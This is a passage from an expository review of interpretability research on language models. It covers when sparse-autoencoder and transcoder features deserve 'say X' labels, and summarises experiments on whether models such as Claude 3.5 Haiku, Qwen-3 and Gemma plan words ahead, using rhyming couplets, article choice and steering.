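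The output score can also be used to choose features for steering. On the AxBench steering benchmark, Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1. This raised the average result for the 9B model from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. The filter therefore improved results by a factor of about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The two- to threefold gain they describe is relative to lower results that the benchmark's creators had published.

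### Why the results depend on depth and architecture

Gemma has tied embeddings, meaning it uses the same vectors to embed tokens and to score them as outputs. Suppose an early feature detects "primary" and adds more of that word's embedding to the residual stream. Projecting the feature's decoder vector onto the vocabulary will then rank "primary" first because it is the word the feature detects, even though many layers of computation still separate the feature from the output.

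Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, show how much this matters by comparing Gemma with Llama-3.1-8B, whose embeddings are not tied. They make two projections for each SAE feature, using only the weights:

$$\ell_E = W_E\, e_i, \qquad \ell_U = W_U\,\text{Norm}(d_i)$$

The rows of $W_E$ are the token embeddings, so $\ell_E$ estimates which input tokens activate the feature. The other projection, $\ell_U$, is the same as VocabProj. A feature counts as aligned with tokens if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and embeddings, and its scores are concentrated on a few tokens.

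In both sizes of Gemma, about a quarter of features passed with the $\ell_U$ projection. The share was high in early layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. The $\ell_E$ projection gave much the same curve. In Llama, the two projections gave different curves. With $\ell_U$, almost no features passed in early layers, but over half passed in the last layer. With $\ell_E$, the share began very high and became negligible after the first third of the model. The exact percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set by inspection, but the shapes of the curves were fairly stable when they changed the thresholds.

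So an early feature in Gemma can look like an output feature simply because the embeddings are tied. The finding that early features have high input scores may not hold for Llama, because the input score also uses the decoder's projection onto the output vocabulary.

To check the projections against the running model, Liu and Deng removed token-aligned features from passages that activated them. This changed the logit of the feature's top token by a median of 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer. Removing other features of similar size changed it by 0.02 to 0.13. The projection therefore identifies tokens that the feature affects, though this comparison measures the size of the change, not its direction.

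### An agent that describes both sides

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li et al., September 2026) introduced DAFI, a language-model agent that describes what activates a feature, what the feature promotes, and how the two are related. It tests each description and can revise it over up to ten rounds. To study what a feature promotes, DAFI normally intervenes where the feature is already active, which avoids the unnatural contexts of TokenChange.

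The output score in this study differs from the one Arad and colleagues used. It is the share of the most promoted tokens' total logit increase that comes from tokens the description covers, minus a penalty for suppressed tokens it also covers. The table shows the average score for 20 features at each of five layers of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers.

| Layer | TokenChange | DAFI |
|---|---|---|
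| 0 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 0.65 |
| 12 | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| 18 | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| 24 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

TokenChange did much better in layers near the output than in early ones, whereas the agent's descriptions were nearly as good in early layers as in late ones. Early features apparently have describable effects on the output, but a single pass often misses them. However, the comparison favours the agent, because the agent revises its descriptions using the same scores that the researchers report.

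For 215 features, the agent's descriptions of what the feature detects and what it promotes both passed the researchers' thresholds. The two had the same meaning in only 29.3% of these features. In 63.7%, they were different but related. For example, one feature in layer 12 responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai. In the other 7%, there was no clear connection, as with a feature that responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry".

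"Same" and "related" meanings are hard to tell apart. The researchers counted construction materials and "mortar" as the same meaning, but legal citations and "statutes" as different ones. When two of them independently classified 40 features, they agreed on 70%. The safer conclusion is that a label for what a feature detects often leaves out something important about what it promotes, and vice versa.

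One of the related pairs shows that an output label can be true and still be a poor choice. A feature in layer 18 responds to "get it right" and promotes "first" and "attempt", as in "get it right the first time". Labeling it "say first" would leave out a clear description of when the feature is active. An output label loses much less for "say 'dag'", because the contexts that activate that feature have little in common except the token that follows.

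Liu and colleagues also tried the output-score filter of Arad and colleagues on the 2B model and found that it didn't improve steering. They used a different judge, different instructions and a different rule for choosing the steering strength, so their finding doesn't refute the result for the 9B model. But it suggests that a high output score on one neutral prompt doesn't guarantee a useful effect elsewhere.

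### Features that suppress the token they precede

In the last layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues often found features that are active immediately before a particular token and lower its logit. In the graph for the question about Dallas, one such feature suppresses "Austin" while the "say Austin" features promote it. Another is active before "rabbit" and suppresses that word, although it promotes "ra" and "bit". The researchers suspect that these features regulate the model's confidence in its output. They don't know exactly what the features do, why they are so common, or why they are prominent only in late layers.

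Any method that uses only the following token would label this feature "say Austin", which is the opposite of its direct effect. The decoder projection reveals the error if the labeler keeps promoted and suppressed tokens separate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not distinguish promotion from suppression.

### Features whose two sides name the same word

A few of the features that Arad and colleagues examined score highly on both input and output. One in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B is active on "contact", has "contact" at the top of its decoder projection, and has an output score of 0.22. But when the researchers amplified the feature, the model repeatedly wrote "lenses", so "say contact" is not a safe label. Amplifying similar features for "long" and "mission" produced "term" and "statement".

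In each case, amplifying the feature has much the same effect as placing the word in the text, and the model continues with whatever often follows it. The better label for the "contact" feature is therefore just "contact". The output score does not capture this because it counts any of the 20 top tokens, and the list for "contact" also includes "lenses".

Such overlap may be common in SAEs, which learn to reconstruct the internal state they read. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used output-side descriptions to build prompts for Gemma features that Neuronpedia listed as never active. They activated 576 of these features, 73% of them with only a start-of-text marker and one token from the feature's own output-side lists. A transcoder's input and output are different states, so what its features detect and what they promote may overlap less.

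### Features that redirect attention

Some features influence the output mainly by changing where the model attends. An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and attends more where they match. Liu and Deng pass each feature's decoder vector through the next layer's query and key weights to get vectors $q_i$ and $k_i$. For a query feature $i$ and a key feature $j$, the contribution to the attention score is

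$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the two vectors. They found features at every depth that specialise in this way in at least one head. Removing a feature that specialises in queries changed the relevant attention by a median of 43 to 2,161 times as much as removing a similar-sized feature without that role. For keys the ratio was 9 to 37. The largest ratios probably reflect comparison features with almost no effect, but the specialised features clearly do influence attention. They need not line up with any recognisable token on either side.

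In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a group of antonym features is active just before the answer when the prompt asks for the opposite of "small". When Lindsey and colleagues replaced them with synonym features at six times their usual strength, the model gave a synonym instead, in English, French and Chinese. The antonym features seem to affect the answer mostly by changing where attention heads attend, which attribution graphs don't show.

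"Say an antonym" would be a misleading label for these features. Almost any adjective is the antonym of another, so a decoder has no fixed class of words to promote. "Antonym" describes the relation the features help the model apply, but doesn't specify which word results.

### When a "say X" label is justified

These cases suggest that a feature deserves a "say X" label only if its activation, its decoder and an intervention all agree.

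A "say X" feature should be active mainly where X comes next or would be plausible, in contexts that otherwise have little in common, and not mainly on X itself. X should also be among the tokens that the feature's decoder promotes most. If X is a class, the top tokens should be recognisable members of it. This decoder test is less reliable in early layers, where tied embeddings can make it return the input token.

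In the intervention, amplifying the feature should make the model more likely to write X itself, not just a word that often follows X. Suppressing the feature where it is normally active should make X less likely. Both effects should be larger than those of random features of similar size. The experimenter should also let the attention patterns change. Ameisen and colleagues hold them fixed during their interventions, so their results leave out any effect a feature has by redirecting attention.

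A description that passes one test gives only weak evidence that it would pass another. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) assesses descriptions with three measures of activation and one of causal effect. It selected the 10% of existing Llama neuron descriptions that scored best on a standard test of how well a description predicts activations. These were only slightly better than average on two of the activation measures, and worse than average on the third, which is whether strong activations are limited to the described concept. The causal measure alone would not be enough to support a "say X" label. It tries negative as well as positive multiples of a neuron's activation and keeps the best result, so a neuron that suppresses X could score as well as one that promotes it.

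The table applies the three tests to the examples above.

| Feature | Where it is active | What the decoder promotes | Effect of intervening | Best label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hair" | not on "hair" itself | "hair" | model writes "hair" | "say hair", if active before "hair" |
| "Austin" suppressor | before "Austin" | lowers "Austin" | none reported | "suppress Austin", provisionally |
| "contact" | on "contact" | "contact", also "lenses" | model writes "lenses" | "contact" |
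| Neuronpedia's "say 8" | before "8" | tokens unrelated to 8 | none reported | "before 8" |
| Antonym group | before an antonym | no fixed word expected | swapping gives a synonym | "antonym" |

A feature can fail the decoder test and still help cause the model to write X, because it may act through later features. If an intervention confirms this effect, "leads to X" would be a more accurate label. The feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku's "say a capital" group whose top tokens look unrelated may be an example. The suppression experiment supports this label for the group, but it doesn't show that the label fits each feature individually.

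## Planned-word features and the test for planning

The best evidence for planned-word features, which represent a word well before the model writes it, comes from rhyming verse. A line has to rhyme and make sense. A model could improvise, writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word, but by then no rhyme may fit the sentence. Or it could choose a rhyme first and write a line that leads up to it. When Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming lines, they expected it to improvise, with rhyme features and meaning features combining at the end of the line to promote a word that satisfied both.

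### The rabbit couplet

The prompt contained a request for a rhyming couplet and the couplet's first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", taking the most likely token at each step.

The researchers built an attribution graph for the word "rabbit" and found that an important part of the circuit was at the newline token between the first and second lines. Features active on "it" activate features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et". These in turn activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". All this happens before the model writes any of the second line. When the model reaches "starving", the "rabbit" features at the newline help activate "say rabbit" features, which promote the word "rabbit". Other features in the full graph promote parts of the possible endings,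 such as the "ab" sound that "rabbit" and "habit" share with "grab".

This circuit therefore contains both planned-word features for "rabbit", which are active at the newline, and "say rabbit" features, which are active just before the output. Finding only the "say rabbit" features would not have been evidence of planning, because an improvising model could use them too.

A second graph, for the word "like", shows that the planned word also affects earlier words in the line. The same "rabbit" features at the newline promote comparison features, which are active before phrases such as "like a". A comparison is a natural way to link a man's hunger to a rabbit, so the model seems to have produced "like" partly because "rabbit" was the planned last word.

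### Changing the planned word

A cross-layer transcoder can misrepresent the intermediate steps of a computation (Section 1), so the researchers had to test these graphs on the real model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote towards the other candidate instead. One result was "His hunger was a powerful habit", which no longer contains the comparison to a rabbit.

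The researchers also tested whether the position of the intervention mattered. Intervening at one token at a time, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and injected a "green" feature from a different poem, which is also active on the word "green". The final word changed only when they intervened at the newline, where the model normally holds a planned word. A feature that promoted "green" directly should have been most effective just before the final word, but this one had no effect there. So it is not simply a "say green" feature that is active early.

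To test whether the effect extended beyond one couplet, the researchers injected the "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it originally wrote "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit", "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". In both cases the injected word overrode the rhyme with "light", but the rest of the line leads up to it.

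Other published examples are less convincing. In a poem about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "who tried to be helpful and green", where nothing leads up to the last word. In a poem about rain, the "rabbit" feature produced "Soft and slow like a timid hare". The researchers list this among their successes, but the line suggests that the feature represents the animal at least as much as the word "rabbit".

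The 70% figure shows that the model can usually use such a feature when someone supplies it, but it doesn't measure how often the model activates one by itself. Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they studied. Their transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may not always plan. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, add that the evidence is a few persuasive examples from one closed model, and that outsiders can't reproduce them.

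### Two conditions for planning

Hanna and Ameisen turned the rabbit case into a general definition. They call it latent planning, to distinguish it from plans that a model writes out in its chain of thought. Suppose the input is $n$ tokens long. The model is planning if it has an internal representation of some later token or concept $t$ that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write $t$ at position $n + k$, where $k > 1$.
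- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write a context that licenses $t$, meaning one in which $t$ fits.

Requiring $k > 1$ excludes the next token; otherwise, every "say X" feature would meet the first condition. The second condition is there because planning normally means working out which steps lead to a goal, and a model that only stores a word for later has not done that.

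Claude 3.5 Haiku meets both conditions on the rabbit couplet. Changing the representation at the newline changed both the last word and the words leading up to it. The evidence for backward planning is more limited. It consists of the graph for "like", the interventions on this couplet and a handful of sample lines. The researchers did not measure how well the new lead-ins suited their endings in general.

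In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2025) also require a feature to encode a future token and to influence the tokens before it. If the feature encodes a future token but has an effect only at the position just before that token, they class the case as improvisation. They exclude cases where the future word already appears in the prompt, since a feature for that word may just be responding to the earlier mention. The rabbit couplet passes this check, although its prompt mentions a carrot, which could have helped activate the rabbit feature.

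Maar and colleagues use the same two terms but define forward planning more weakly, requiring only that an earlier representation encode something about the later word. They call planning "successful" only if the representation helps cause the word and the intermediate tokens make that word more likely. The condition on intermediate tokens is useful because an intervention could change the middle of a line without making it fit the new ending any better.

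### Why decoding a future word is not enough

Much earlier work tested only whether later text could be decoded from a model's activations, usually with a probe, a small separate model that researchers train to predict something from those activations. If a probe can predict the word "rabbit" from the activations at the newline, that doesn't necessarily mean the model has planned to write it.

Hanna and Ameisen disagree. One of their counterexamples is a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the later numbers from the model's state at any point, but the model can write them without a plan by adding 2 to the previous number each time. A model that always writes the same token is just as predictable. Probes can also pick up information that a model holds but never uses.

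Requiring the representation to cause the later word isn't sufficient either, as their other example shows. Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and then writes "is Austin". It may already have an "Austin" representation at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later, which would meet the first condition. But predicting "is" doesn't require knowing the capital of Texas, so the "Austin" representation probably has no part in producing it. In that case, the model has looked up the answer early and kept it until needed, without using it to choose the word in between.

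Hanna and Ameisen apply this argument to three lines of earlier work. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the later tokens of the open model GPT-J-6B from a single internal state. In their best method, they transplanted the state into an unrelated prompt optimised for the purpose and let the model continue. This recovered later tokens with over 48% accuracy at some layers. For the token after next, a baseline that used only the preceding word was 20.1% accurate.

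In one of Pal and colleagues' examples, the prompt is "Madison Square Garden is located in", and the state at "in" contains information about "York" as well as "New". This shows that a single state can contain information about more than the next word. However, "New York" is one name, and a model that has retrieved it will have information about both halves. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that Pal and colleagues didn't describe this as planning.

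In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained probes on a model's state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything, to predict features of the whole response. These included its length, the number of reasoning steps in a maths solution, the animal in a story and the final answer to a multiple-choice question. The probes did better than chance. By the researchers' definition, any probe that does non-trivially well is evidence of planning, so they concluded that the models plan at least part of their responses in advance.

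The third target is work on whole paragraphs. In *ParaScopes: Do Language Models Plan the Upcoming Paragraph?*, Pochinkov (2025) took the internal state at a paragraph break in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and tried to decode the next paragraph from it. The decoded text was about as close to the real paragraph as what the model wrote after seeing that paragraph's first five tokens. Hanna and Ameisen count this among the studies that treat decoding as planning, which is a little harsh, because Pochinkov calls the evidence for "explicit planning" weak. Their criticism better fits the follow-up, *ParaScopes*, in which Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) define planning at a given scale as the ability to decode content of that scale before the model generates it. They chose this definition to test for planning without taking a view on the mechanism, and they concede that a sufficiently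 complex probe might infer a plan that isn't there.

### Testing a decoded animal

Hanna and Ameisen repeated one of the experiments by Dong and colleagues and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing a new animal. They kept the stories with the four most common animals and trained a probe to predict the animal from the last token of the prompt. For Llama-3-8B, the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first, compared with about 0.25 for guessing. Two of the Qwen-3 models came close to 0.6, and the others scored below 0.5.

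The researchers then replaced the model's state at that last token, at every layer, with its state from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the information the probe had read there determined the animal, the model should have written the second animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model tested. In most cases the animal didn't change.

This is a good reason not to treat a successful probe as proof of a plan. The models may still have had a plan, because the intervention left all the other prompt tokens unchanged. As Hanna and Ameisen note, if several representations help to determine the animal, an experimenter would have to change all of them. But they doubt that the models planned backward at all. One model's continuation mentioned a "small, curious fox", adjectives that would suit many other animals equally well.

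Ma and Rui (2026) make the same distinction in *Where's the Plan?*, using "planning-compatible representations" for what a probe can find and "causally active planning sites" for places where replacing the state redirects the output.

### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen used the choice between "a" and "an" as a task that does require some preparation. A model that is about to name a profession usually has to write one of these first, and the right choice depends on a word it hasn't written yet. Each prompt gave a completed example, such as one about a biologist, followed by an unfinished sentence like "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next token is "an", because the word after it should be "accountant".

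Their dataset contains 458 professions and other nouns, of which 105 need "an". They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. All of them did well on the nouns that need "a", as expected, since "a" is much more common both in English and in the dataset. The 0.6B and 1.7B models wrote "a" every time, so their recall of "an" (the share of "an" cases they got right) was zero. Recall improved steadily through the middle sizes and was above 80% for the 14B model.

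The attribution graphs suggest how the larger models succeed. On the accountant prompt, the 14B model's features for "accountant" are active on the token "is", before the model has written the article. These feed into a "say acc" group, which promotes the beginning of the word. Both groups are planned-word features in this report's sense, because the word isn't the next token. They activate features that promote "an", which the model then writes.

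To test these graphs on every example, the researchers needed an automatic way to find the planned-word features. They chose features that were active on the last token of the prompt and either promoted the planned word (or the start of it) or had that word in at least five of their ten most activating texts. They then changed these features in two ways:

- On examples that a model got right, they set the features to zero. The probability of the correct article fell, but only where the answer was "an".
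- On examples that it got wrong, they raised the features to five times their usual activation. The probability of "an" rose sharply where "an" was correct, and slightly more in larger models. There was almost no effect where "a" was correct.

The difference between the two articles makes sense if the model writes "a" by default and needs the planned word only for "an", the less common case. Changing randomly chosen features didn't produce this pattern. Setting them to zero occasionally did some harm, and multiplying them by five didn't help.

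The amplification also worked in the 4B and 8B models, which often chose the wrong article without it. These models seem to have the connection from the planned word to the article but don't always use it. When they wrongly chose "a", they had far fewer planned-word features active than when they correctly chose "an". Hanna and Ameisen therefore describe the models' planning mechanisms as nascent. The two smallest models seldom had any planned-word features active, whether they chose the right article or not.

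### Blocking the indirect effects

A simpler explanation of these results is that the decoder vector of an "accountant" feature might happen to point in roughly the same direction as the unembedding vector for "an". The feature would then raise the logit for "an" directly, by the formula in Section 1. If some other mechanism promotes both articles whenever a noun is due, this would be enough to produce the right article. The feature's effect on the article would still be causal, but it would look more like word association than working back from a noun to the article that must precede it.

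Hanna and Ameisen checked this by repeating the interventions with all the model's other features frozen at their original values. The planned-word features could then affect the output directly but not by activating later features, and the effects were much weaker. Setting the planned-word features to zero did less damage, and multiplying them by five hurt as often as it helped. So most of the original effect must have passed through later features, and the "say a/an" features in the graphs are the obvious candidates.

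The researchers measured how these interventions affected the article, so the results bear mainly on backward planning. In another experiment, they steered the models with planned-word features during unrelated children's stories, and the models often wrote the word. This is the most direct evidence that the same kind of feature causes the later noun. The models seldom put "a" or "an" in front of the word, which is further evidence that the features don't promote the articles by themselves. The effect on the article apparently depends on a context that already calls for one.

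The planning here is also very short-range. "Accountant" comes two tokens after the end of the prompt, the smallest distance the definition allows, whereas "rabbit" was a whole line away. Hanna and Ameisen found little sign of backward planning when the same models completed couplets.

### Is "an accountant" a single unit?

A sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models plan. Perhaps a model treats "an accountant" as one long word that happens to take several tokens to write. Writing "an" would then require no more planning than writing the first syllable of "accountant".

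Hanna and Ameisen reply with a second task, where the model must choose between "is" and "are". A typical example is "At first there were 2 cats. Then, 1 went away. Now, there". The model should continue with "is" because the next number is 1. They argue that "is 1" is much less plausible as a single stored word than "an accountant" is. The model also has to work out the number by subtraction before it can choose the verb. The dataset has 360 examples with different numbers and animals.

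The table compares how the models did on the less common form in each task.

| Model size | Needs "an" | Needs "is" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | always wrote "a" | failed |
| 4B | partly successful | just below chance |
| 8B | partly successful | perfect |
| 14B | over 80% correct | perfect |

The smaller models failed to choose the right verb even though they could do the arithmetic. When the researchers supplied the correct verb, every model gave the right number. When they supplied the wrong verb, the smaller models still gave the right number, producing sentences like "there are 1 dog". These models didn't use the answer in time to choose the verb, which illustrates the difference between having the information for a later word and planning with it.

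The internal evidence resembles that for "a" and "an", with some gaps. In many graphs, a feature for the number 1 activates features that promote "is". When the correct verb was "is", setting the planned-number features to zero generally made it less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. Freezing the other features again made the interventions less effective, though the drop was smaller than for the articles. Features for larger numbers were less common, either because the models represent those numbers differently or because the transcoders missed them.

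Two of the other results also count against the single-unit objection, although Hanna and Ameisen present them for different purposes. If the models stored "an accountant" as one unit, steering with its features should usually have produced the article along with the noun, but it seldom did. When the researchers put the wrong article into the prompt, the best models still wrote the intended noun in 30–40% of cases, so the noun isn't firmly attached to the right article. Together with the verb task, these results make the objection fairly weak, at least for the larger models.

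### Steering other models towards a different answer

Maar and colleagues tested article choice in 23 open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method doesn't need a transcoder. They wrote questions whose answers were nouns such as "eye" or "heart" and averaged a model's internal state over the questions for each noun, at one layer and one token position near the end of the question. To steer a model from "eye" to "heart", they added this vector to the residual stream at that position:

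$$s = 1.5\,\big(\bar{x}_{\text{heart}} - \bar{x}_{\text{eye}}\big)$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average state for each noun. In all 23 models, steering made the target noun more common and shifted the articles toward the one that fits it. For example, when the target was "heart", the models used "a" more often and "an" less often. On questions that strongly suggested the original noun, the target appeared much less often than in answers to its own questions. The researchers think the models probably spread information about the answer over several positions and layers, so changing one affects only part of it.

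These results suggest planning in much smaller models than Hanna and Ameisen's results do, but the two studies measured different things. Maar and colleagues looked for any shift in how often a model wrote each article. A model can show a small shift and still prefer "a" every time in Hanna and Ameisen's stricter test.

The steering vector, which is the difference between two averages, may also contain information about the article itself, because every pair contrasts a noun that takes "a" with one that takes "an". Steering could then change the article directly rather than through the planned noun. This is less of a problem in the Qwen-3 experiments, because their features were for particular words.

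A smaller experiment by Maar and colleagues comes closer to separating the two explanations. They asked Gemma3 27B questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and started its answer with "Now there". The model would normally continue with "are 3". When they steered it towards the answer 1 at the question mark, it wrote "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time on this question.

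The change in the verb alone might have caused the change in the number. To check, the researchers wrote "is" into the prompt without steering, and the model never answered "1". So on at least some questions, the steering must have changed a representation of the number and not just the verb.

Steering changed the answer from 3 to 1 on only 9% of all the test questions. In the opposite direction, it changed "is" to "are" in about half of cases but never changed the number from 1 to 3. In that direction, it altered the verb without altering any plan for the number, as would happen if the vector carried information about the verb itself. The control might also be less informative in other models, because the largest Qwen-3 models tended to continue with "1" when Hanna and Ameisen gave them "is" where "are" was correct.

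### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

Hanna and Ameisen had less success in Spanish, where the article depends on the gender of the noun. A prompt describing a sea animal with eight tentacles should lead to "el", because the Spanish word for octopus, "pulpo", is masculine. No model chose the feminine "la" in more than 60% of the cases that needed it, and changing the planned-word features had little effect. Few such features were active, and those few responded to the English word, which has no grammatical gender. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that Qwen-3 is not very capable in languages other than English and Chinese.

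Tests in Chinese gave better results. Chinese uses a measure word between a number and a noun, much as English speakers say "four head of cattle", and the choice of measure word depends on the noun. The researchers wrote ten sentences that each led up to a different measure word. When they suppressed the planned-noun features in one sentence and inserted those from another, the models produced the other sentence's measure word in 20% to 52% of cases. Larger models generally did better.

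The mechanism differed from the one for "a" and "an", however. The graphs often contained features for saying measure words in general, but not always one for the specific word required. With the other features frozen, the interventions kept about half their effect, a larger share than for the English articles. Some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns, so a feature for the noun may promote them directly. In those cases, the simpler explanation ruled out for "an" may be largely correct.

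## Whether other models plan their rhymes

The rabbit couplet from Claude 3.5 Haiku is still the clearest example of a model preparing a word a line ahead. Other models' ability to write rhyming couplets doesn't show that they plan them. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, researchers gave the rabbit couplet's first line to Gemma-2-2B Instruct, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." When they suppressed the model's "habit" features, the words leading up to the rhyme stayed the same. Their working hypothesis is that this model improvises, and that cues about sound and theme combine late in the line to select a rhyme.

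Four larger sets of experiments on open models appear to contradict each other. Maar and colleagues tested 23 models and call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present from 1 billion parameters upwards. Ma and Rui tested 14 models and found only one that uses rhyme information at the newline, where Claude holds its planned words. Much of the disagreement arises because the researchers intervened at different points in the couplet.

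### Steering the rhyme in 23 models

Maar and colleagues used ten families of rhyming words, such as those that rhyme with "night". For each family they collected 105 first lines, mostly written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept 20 for testing. To steer a model from one family to another, they used the difference between its average states for the two, as in their experiments on articles. They added this vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, using the position and layer that worked best for each model.

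In most of the models, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. Given the line "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B normally ended the second line with "every trick", but when steered towards "-ain" it tended to end it with "sun and rain". The models that were exceptions rhymed poorly even without steering.

The researchers used a test called last-word regeneration to find out whether the rest of the line also adapts. They took a second line that a model had written, removed its last word and the whole first line, and had the model fill in the missing word. The prompt then no longer calls for a rhyme, so if the model still tends to pick a word from the right rhyme family, the remaining words must make such a word more likely. Every model picked these words more often than chance. Lines written under steering favoured the target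 rhyme about as strongly as ordinary lines favoured the original one.

This is the main support for the claim that planning is universal. The steered lines are better evidence than the ordinary ones, because the topic of an ordinary line could be enough to make its rhyme likely. A couplet about a dark evening will tend to end in "night" whether or not the model plans. Steering doesn't entirely remove this problem, since the average over "-ight" lines could capture light and darkness as well as the sound, though the researchers replaced the most unbalanced sets of lines so that no single word dominated.

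### How Qwen-3 finds a rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen reached a less favourable conclusion about lead-ins. They had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then had smaller Qwen-3 models write the second lines. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of the time, or 80% counting rhymes that match only in the vowel, such as "craze" and "page".

They then traced up to 100 successful rhymes per model. In the larger models, the attribution graphs show little sign of planning for most of the second line. Close to its end, features that represent nearing the end of a line of poetry become active. These features cause attention heads to attend to the end of the first line, where other features mark the line ending. The heads copy features for the sound of that ending, which then promote rhyming words.

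Interventions support this account. When the researchers amplified the "near end of line" features early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two words too soon. Some lines rhymed several times, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the same features cut the larger models' rhyming rate to below 20% on couplets that they had all rhymed without the intervention. This behavior is close to the improvisation that Lindsey and colleagues expected to find in Claude.

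Next, the researchers tried to swap the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they set the features for its sound to −3 times their original activation and added the sound features from another couplet at seven times theirs. The larger models then wrote the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a moderate success given that they normally rhymed at most 60% of the time. In the 8B and 14B models, steering also changed the words leading up to the rhyme more than random sampling did.

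But the new lead-ins didn't suit the new rhyme any better than the old ones. The researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered line and had the model finish each while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It produced that rhyme equally often in both cases. Without steering, it returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, even after a lead-in it had written under steering. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models plan their rhymes forward but not backward.

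Maar and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models, and found that lead-ins favoured the steered rhyme. Their test was probably more sensitive, because with the first line removed, even a slight preference in the remaining words can raise the rate above chance. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the steering in place, and these may have outweighed a slight preference. Their automatic search for sound features also missed many of them, so the steering may have left part of the original rhyme intact. The two results are compatible if lead-ins suit their rhymes a little, but much less than "His hunger was like a starving" suits "rabbit".

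A few of the graphs for the 14B model contained features for a specific word. One such feature promotes "night" and is active before the model writes "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen call these "say X" features, but they count as planned-word features if they also help to produce the words before X.

To test this, the researchers used such features to steer models during unrelated children's stories. Steering with the "night" feature added "in the night" to a sentence about a girl who saw a cat. A "dream" feature often produced "recurring dream" or "American dream". In the 14B model, however, only about 10% of the outputs contained the feature's word, were coherent and had a suitable lead-in. The features were also rare in the couplets. They are evidence that the model sometimes prepares a short phrase rather than a whole line.

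### What the model has read and what it will write

Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all 23 models that Maar and colleagues tested, usually in lower layers. If that word is "brick", the model's state there must contain information about how "brick" sounds, or the model couldn't rhyme with it. Adding a vector for "-ain" at that position is much like changing the first line so that it ends in "pain". Any model that can rhyme should then rhyme with "pain", including one that chooses its rhyme at the last moment. The change of rhyme therefore shows that the model uses the word it has read, but not that it has already chosen a word to write.

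The newline is more informative because it has no sound of its own. If changing the model's state there changes the rhyme, the model must have moved information about the rhyme to the newline before starting the second line. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the newline in only two models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

Even these two models may represent only the rhyme sound, not a chosen word. In Gemma 2 9B, the researchers found a sparse autoencoder feature that is active on words rhyming with "night". It is also active on the newline after the first line of such a couplet, but not on the newline after the second, where there is nothing left to rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B doesn't single out the first newline. When the researchers steered Gemma 2 9B at that newline, using the "night" feature and another for words rhyming with "deep", a couplet whose first line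 ended in "weep" took an "-ight" rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts. The "night" feature clearly affects the ending, but it represents a family of words, whereas Claude's "rabbit" feature represents one.

The best test of whether a model plans a specific word used "night" and "light". Both rhyme with the first line, "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight", so information about the sound doesn't distinguish them. Steering at the newline changed the probability of either word by at most 20% in Gemma 2 9B and 50% in Gemma 3 27B. Of the open-model experiments, this one comes closest to the choice between "rabbit" and "habit", and it suggests that the larger model's newline state influences which word it picks. But Maar and colleagues document only one prompt, and they built the vectors from a handful of lines written to suggest each word, so the vectors may represent a topic, such as darkness,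 rather than a planned word.

A model can also adapt its lead-in without choosing a word in advance. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. They mostly affect the output at a few points, usually late in the line. Copying only these heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one recovered 59% to 93% of the effect of steering on the next word in four couplets. Later MLP layers turn the heads' information about sound into specific words.

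A model that repeatedly attends to "brick" in this way can raise the probability of words that lead to a rhyme, even if it hasn't yet selected "trick". This would explain how the words before a rhyme can fit it in models where steering at the newline has no effect.

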